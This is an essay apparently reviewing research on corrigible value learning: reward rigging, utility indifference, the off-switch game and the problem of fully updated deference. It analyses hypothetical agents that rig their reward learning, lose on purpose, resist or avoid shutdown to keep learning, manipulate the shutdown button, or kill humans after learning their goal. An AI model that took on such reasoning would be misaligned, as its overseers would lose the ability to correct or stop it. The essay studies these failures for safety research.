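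The commenter is right that Dewey's agent has a proper utility function, but such a function can still favor not asking. A fixed function over histories can give 1.5 to "did not ask, three deaths" and 1 to "asked, one cake", and an agent that maximizes it will consistently avoid the question. Assuming that the agent's weights are beliefs about something its own acts can't change would prevent this. A commenter on the 2012 post suggests building this assumption in by letting a "world" specify what would happen under every strategy the agent might choose. If the programmer would say "cake" when asked, the agent is in a cake world whether it asks or not.

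### Riggable and influenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) turns these ideas into two formal conditions. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history, as Dewey's utility functions do. A learning process is a rule P(R | h) that gives the probability of R given a history h. An environment μ sets the probability of each observation after any history and action, much like the commenter's "worlds".

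A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h)

In an *uninfluenceable* learning process, the agent's actions can reveal the reward function but can't alter it. A process is *unriggable* if the average reward function the agent expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

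"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" gives the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Becoming a banker is worth 10 if the answer is "banker", and becoming a doctor is worth 1 if the answer is "doctor". If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, the learning process is uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent can't change the answer. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can pick a career by picking a parent. If each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss, the process is unriggable, because either parent says "banker" half the time. It is still influenceable, because when the parents would give different answers, the child's choice of parent decides which career is right.

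A riggable process can make an agent choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because that gives 10 − 1 = 9 while asking the father gives 1, even though asking the father is better under either reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never sacrifices reward in this way, and that every riggable process leads to such a sacrifice after some relabeling of its reward functions.

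An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward function keeps a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

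They also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, on a large enough set of environments, with the same average reward function after every history. The two processes lead to the same behavior, so the chess agent would still lose on purpose with the uninfluenceable one. In the example of the coin-tossing parents, the equivalent process uses the reward function 1.5·R_banker − 0.5·R_doctor where both parents would say "banker", which neither parent asked for.

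Their remedy is to define the goal by what would have happened under some default policy. An agent told to maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour can write its own function and put it there. If the agent is instead told to maximize the function the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched the agent on, changing the contents doesn't change its goal.

The test takes place in a small grid where money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it stays split evenly between banker and doctor. The counterfactual agent's goal is whatever the mother would say, and the test scores both agents by that goal, treating it as the correct one.

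| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | Its correct score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.5 | **9.9** |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | **0.9** |
| Independent | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | **5.0** |
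| Sure to agree, answer unknown | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

A learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, note that a counterfactual doesn't help if people are meant to control the agent in the actual world.

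One example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards by serving drinks to anyone who wears one. Humans check only one customer in a hundred. Giving wristbands to everybody earns the robot a reward of 0.99 per customer, while giving them only to people who look old enough earns about 0.5. One proposed solution is to compensate the robot when its job changes, so that it hands out wristbands as if it would never serve a drink.

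### Paying an agent to change its values

Armstrong had proposed this kind of payment for value learning in *Proper value learning through indifference*. The agent there maximizes what Armstrong calls a meta-utility function, consisting of its current utility function v plus constants left over from earlier changes. When an approved source of evidence replaces v with w, the total changes like this:

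v + constants → w + E(v | v→v) − E(w | v→w) + constants

Here v→w means that the change succeeds, and v→v means that it fails, which is very unlikely. The compensation has the same form as the term C that an agent receives for an effective press of the shutdown button.

The idea comes from ordinary bargaining, where a person will change jobs if compensated for the difference in value between the old job and the new one. The compensation for switching from v to w subtracts the expected value of w itself, because valuing both outcomes by v alone can leave the agent with a loss. For example, if w is v − 10, the agent behaves the same after the change, so the compensation calculated with v alone would be 0 and the agent would lose 10 by switching.

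Suppose the agent in the earlier example is pursuing V_1, expects a utility of 10, and is about to change to V_2, under which it expects 4. It receives 10 − 4 = 6 when it changes, so it still expects 10 in total. If keeping the overseer from naming V_2 would reduce its utility by 1, interfering would leave it with 9, so it doesn't interfere.

Armstrong proves that such an agent maximizes v until the change and w afterward, without planning for the change. If it can gain 3 units of v now or 5 after the change, it waits for the 5, as a permanent v-maximizer would. After the change, it doesn't take them because it no longer cares about v. A reader of the forum post pointed out that this isn't conservation of expected ethics, since an agent with that property would already act on w if it knew the change was coming. Armstrong agreed and said the scheme guarantees only that the agent doesn't care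 about changes to its values.

Another reader objected that the AI merely "holds still" while someone imposes values on it, and that it wouldn't resist a saboteur or an accident. Armstrong answered that only designated changes trigger the compensatory reward, and that the agent will defend its meta-utility function against all other changes. This addresses accidents such as corrupted memory, but not a saboteur who gains access to the channel for designated changes.

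The scheme also removes the motive to learn. In the example with the overseer, an ordinary value learner expects a utility of 7 with an honest answer and 5 without one, so it would give up as much as 2 units of utility for the answer and would protect the overseer's ability to give it. An indifferent agent expects the same utility whatever happens to its values, so it would give up nothing for the answer and has no reason to protect that ability. *Learning values versus indifference* considers a compromise that raises the less rewarding goal to the level of the other. Adding 6 to V_2 would give the agent an expected utility of 10 for asking honestly, 9 for forcing the answer and 8 for not asking, so it would ask honestly. But Armstrong thought the approach had many problems and couldn't get it to work.

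The 2015 paper suggests adding a separate preference for learning to the indifference. An agent with this preference would again have an incentive to influence what it hears. For example, it might avoid a person whose contrary opinion would make it less sure of values it had already learned.

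## Why uncertainty about its goal may not make an agent defer

Utility indifference removes an agent's reason to resist shutdown without giving it a reason to welcome it. Uncertainty about its goal seems to give it such a reason. If an agent is unsure what it should want and thinks people know more about this than it does, someone reaching for the off-switch is evidence that it is doing something wrong.

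An agent that defers to people only because they know more about its goal no longer has a reason to defer if it can learn what they know. This is called the problem of fully updated deference.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the argument that uncertainty about its goal would make an agent defer as a game between a human and a robot. The robot wants to maximize the human's utility, but doesn't know the utility U_a of a certain action. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U_a, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

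A rational human allows the action when U_a is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. A robot that waits therefore gets the good actions and avoids the bad ones:

gain from waiting = E[max(U_a, 0)] − max(E[U_a], 0)

The main theorem is that this gain is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, who co-invented the game. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and believes its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6·30 = 18.

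Asking is better than booking outright only because Alice's answer depends on what the hotel is worth to her. If a random fault cancelled 40 percent of proposed bookings, good and bad alike, asking would be worth 0.6·10 = 6 and Rob would book outright.

The gain from asking shrinks as the robot grows more confident. If the range runs from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9·45 = 40.5. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences has no reason to wait for anyone who might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think not waiting is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

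They also work out the case of a human who makes mistakes mainly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

gain from waiting = σ²·S − |μ|·C

where S is the average rate at which the human's chance of approving rises with U_a, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favors waiting, provided that the human's choices respond to what the action is worth.

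Designers can't simply add uncertainty until the robot always waits, because a very uncertain robot is bad at choosing what to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Pushing it to wait more reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

The game has only one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about its goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

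### The option of learning first

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explores that possibility with an agent that initially considers three utility functions, U_1, U_2 and U_3, equally likely to be right. No outcome is close to the best for all three. The agent also believes that people know which function is right, in the sense that if U_2 is right, for example, people left to themselves will do things that score well under U_2.

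Suppose the agent comes to favor U_1 and starts acting on it, and then sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It concludes that U_1 is wrong and gives U_2 and U_3 a probability of one half each. Let u be the outcome of its best compromise between them, and let v_2 and v_3 be what people would bring about after shutdown in the two cases. The agent prefers shutting down to compromising if

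0.5·U_2(u) + 0.5·U_3(u) < 0.5·U_2(v_2) + 0.5·U_3(v_3)

For example, suppose the agent is unsure which of two utility functions is correct. It can reach 10 under either one, but only through an outcome worth 0 under the other, and its best compromise is worth 5 under both. People are less capable and would reach only 7, but they would be pursuing the correct function. The agent therefore prefers to shut down if these are its only options, but one more option would change that preference.

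| Option | If U_2 is right | If U_3 is right | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with U_1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U_2 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Switch to U_3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Best compromise | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn, then optimize | 9 | 9 | **9** |

With the last option, the agent loses 1 unit for the time and effort of finding out which function is right. It then has people's knowledge as well as its own greater ability, so they have nothing left to offer it.

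Without that option, it would be fairly easy to get an agent to defer, provided its candidate utility functions were different enough. If the only candidates are paperclips and staples, a universe with half of each will probably score better than anything people would do. But a realistic agent would have far more than three candidates, and the compromise gets worse as their number grows. With ten equally likely functions that have nothing in common, an agent that split its effort equally among them might score only 1, and people would only need to beat that. Adding candidates doesn't make an agent defer if it expects to find out which one is right.

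Neth distinguishes between deferring and learning. A robot that defers is bound by the human's answer, while a robot that merely learns the answer can still act against it. The distinction makes no difference in the original off-switch game, because the robot there would always choose to follow the answer.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) retells the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. People argue that it should let them switch it off, since they know the color and it doesn't. The AI asks what the color is, they say red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

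Soares and colleagues gave a similar example in 2015. Programmers tell an agent to maximize the internal satisfaction of all humans, expecting to express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. The agent has a reason to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it will still resist being turned off when people want it to stop drugging them. It is uncertain only about which drug to use, so the programmers' objection to the drugging does not address its uncertainty.

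### Making the goal unlearnable

A designer might try to remove the last option by making the agent believe that it can't learn from any observation whether U_2 or U_3 is right. This belief conflicts with the agent's reason for deferring, which was that it expected people to act differently depending on which function is right. If they do, the agent can learn which one is right by watching them.

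The designer could instead make the agent believe that people would behave the same way in both cases. For shutdown to be worth 7, that behavior would then have to score 7 under both functions. An agent at least as capable as people could do the same things itself, so its best compromise would be worth at least 7, not 5. The other premise of deference, that no single policy does well under all the candidate functions, would therefore be false.

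Completely cutting the link with human behavior doesn't work either. The agent would then have no reason to think people are better than it is at serving its goal, so it would maximize the average of the remaining utility functions.

### Resistance before the learning is done

An agent can have a reason to resist shutdown before it knows which utility function it will end up with. If it already expects staying on and learning to be worth 9 and shutting down to be worth 7, it has a reason to protect itself now. Arbital argues that if people can predict that an agent will eventually want to run things without interference, a sufficiently advanced agent can predict this too and will act accordingly from the start. Even reasoning below the human level might be enough to make this prediction.

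The same argument applies to changes in the meta-utility function. Suppose the programmers notice that ΔU will lead the agent to the wrong values and want to replace it with a better rule. The agent judges the replacement by its current ΔU. If keeping ΔU is worth 9 by that standard and replacing it is worth 2, the agent has a reason to prevent the replacement, just as it would with a single fixed utility function.

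So the agent will be about as willing to accept correction as one that had the ideal target T as its utility function from the start. If T is very close to what people value, this may not matter much. The designers could tell the agent to improve itself as fast as it can, and it would be careful while learning once it understood that the world is fragile and that it would do better by waiting. A rule that leads to human values may also be much simpler than a full description of them. But according to Arbital, by 2017 nobody had formally proposed such a rule without others immediately finding a serious fault in it.

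A gap between T and human values doesn't always lead to conflict. The same outcomes may be best under both, or the agent may have a limited task that leaves most of the world alone. The agent may also lose more by resisting shutdown than it gains. If people would reach 8.9 after shutdown instead of 7, and resisting would take 0.2 off the agent's result, the agent would get 8.8 by resisting and 8.9 by shutting down, so it would shut down.

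### Whether the agent would be wrong to refuse

In an exchange with Yudkowsky, also published on Astral Codex Ten, Russell argued that "keep observing" is just another action the robot can propose in the off-switch game. If observing is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. If it might do harm, for example by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, the robot can't be certain people would allow it, so it should ask.

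Uncertainty about its goal gives an agent reason to defer if people press the off switch only when stopping is better by the agent's own target. In the three-function example, people are about to press it when the agent expects 9 from carrying on and 7 from stopping. Either they are making a mistake or the agent's target is not what they value.

If U_2 is what people value, an agent that refuses to shut down gets them 9 by their own values instead of 7, and stopping it would have been a mistake. If the agent is wrong to think it can reach 9, the problem is a false belief, which could make an agent with any goal dangerous. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference reduces to two others: a prior that rules out people's true values, and the difficulty of keeping an agent's beliefs accurate when competing developers may favor agents that get things done over agents that judge their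 own uncertainty well.

Russell also said that the paperclip story works only if the designers choose a prior that gives zero probability to everything except paperclips in one of three colors. If the prior leaves out people's true utility function but includes one that would get them 99.9 percent of the achievable utility, the agent will probably do far better for them than they could do on their own.

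Yudkowsky replied that any rule people can currently state would settle on something so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about. With a perfect rule, people could trust the agent to act alone, but it still wouldn't let them shut it down. If they had left out one line of code, the agent wouldn't let them add it.

I think the reply about priors succeeds in showing where the error comes from.

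An off-switch is meant for cases where the designers have left the correct utility function out of the agent's candidates without noticing. Ordinary updating can't repair that omission, because a candidate that starts with probability 0 stays at 0 whatever the agent observes.

A less rigid reasoner might realize that the right hypothesis isn't on its list. It should suspect this if well-informed, plainly frightened people ask it to stop and all its hypotheses together gave that a one-in-a-billion chance. It could then add new hypotheses and keep learning. Some defenders of value learning think this is all the deference anyone should want. In their view, a reasoner that understands human values better than the people instructing it should eventually treat their instructions as further data, much as the car treats the toddler's.

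Making an agent uncertain about its goal therefore doesn't solve the hard part of value learning, which is finding a procedure that gives the right answer once the agent has the evidence. Many designers wanted a correctable agent so that they wouldn't have to solve this first. However, the agent may still have things to learn for a long time, and until it runs out, designers might improve their account of human values quickly enough to keep up with more capable agents.

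How much this helps depends on what the agent expects. Suppose it thinks its attempt to learn has a 40 percent chance of succeeding, and that it will fall back on the compromise if the attempt fails. Staying on is then worth 0.4·9 + 0.6·5 = 6.6, so it shuts down. If it puts the chance of success above one half, it resists shutdown.

### When people's answers are unreliable

Neth argues that the off-switch result is fragile even without the option of learning elsewhere. In the case where Rob values the hotel at between −10 and 90, suppose that Alice's answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε, because she is lying or deceiving herself or because Rob mishears her. Asking and obeying is then worth 40.5 − 41·ε, which falls below the 40 for booking outright once ε exceeds about 1.2 percent. At 2 percent, Rob would book the hotel even after hearing her say no.

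This may be reasonable if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify the right goal, since the robot would defer anyway. If deference depends on the prior, they have to get the prior right instead, and that may be just as hard. The stakes may also be much higher than those of a hotel booking, as with a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange.

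The result also assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may turn down free information because the information might mislead it. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and a realistic agent should allow for some chance that its updating will go wrong. Neth notes that any such chance makes it rational to refuse information in some situations.

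### What might be added to uncertainty

The designers want a shutdown button because the agent may reach the wrong answer even after considering all the evidence. Arbital suggests looking for a way to give the agent the same belief about itself. This is difficult because an agent that sees people moving toward the button will normally just update on this evidence and then trust its new conclusion.

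Yudkowsky compares the belief the agent would need with a puzzle called Death in Damascus. A traveler must either stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be the wrong choice. Taking the warning into account doesn't help, because Death has already allowed for that. Similarly, the agent would have to believe that any conclusion it reaches about its goal will be wrong, even after allowing for this belief, and that people would do better. Unlike the traveler, the agent can escape the problem by shutting down. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent the puzzle well, but it isn't clear that designers could adapt the reasoning of any of them for this purpose.

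In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) keep the uncertainty and add incomplete preferences and non-Archimedean utilities. In their version of the off-switch game, the robot learns from a set of the human's choices. If the human sometimes makes mistakes, deferring can be the robot's best choice only if the robot is uncertain about the human's utility. In 1,000 simulated games with 30 noisy choices each, a robot that used only a single best estimate of the human's utility never deferred.

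Their first addition is incomplete preferences. Someone who cares about two things may be unable to rank two options, and if forced to choose may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot will treat the inconsistency as error and have less reason to defer, so the authors let people say that they can't compare the options.

The second addition is a strict priority for shutdown instructions. The robot compares plans first by whether they obey the instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no number of tasks can outweigh the instruction. A fixed bonus for obedience would not be enough, because a robot with a bonus of 50 would disobey if that let it finish six tasks worth 10 each. Under strict priority, the robot's obedience no longer depends on its uncertainty about people's preferences, so it doesn't weaken as the robot learns more about them.

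Benavoli and colleagues answer several of Neth's objections. They allow for human error from the start, and argue that approximate updating is still much better than ignoring uncertainty. But when the human is fallible, their theorem shows that deference is optimal only under certain conditions. They also agree that how an agent should keep updating its beliefs over time is still an open question.

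The priority rule also takes the instruction as given. A robot fully satisfies the first criterion whether it obeys "carry on" or "shut down", so if it can influence which instruction it receives, only the task distinguishes the two, and the task favors "carry on". Benavoli and colleagues leave time out of their model, and note that an agent that plans ahead might accept a loss now to manipulate the button later.
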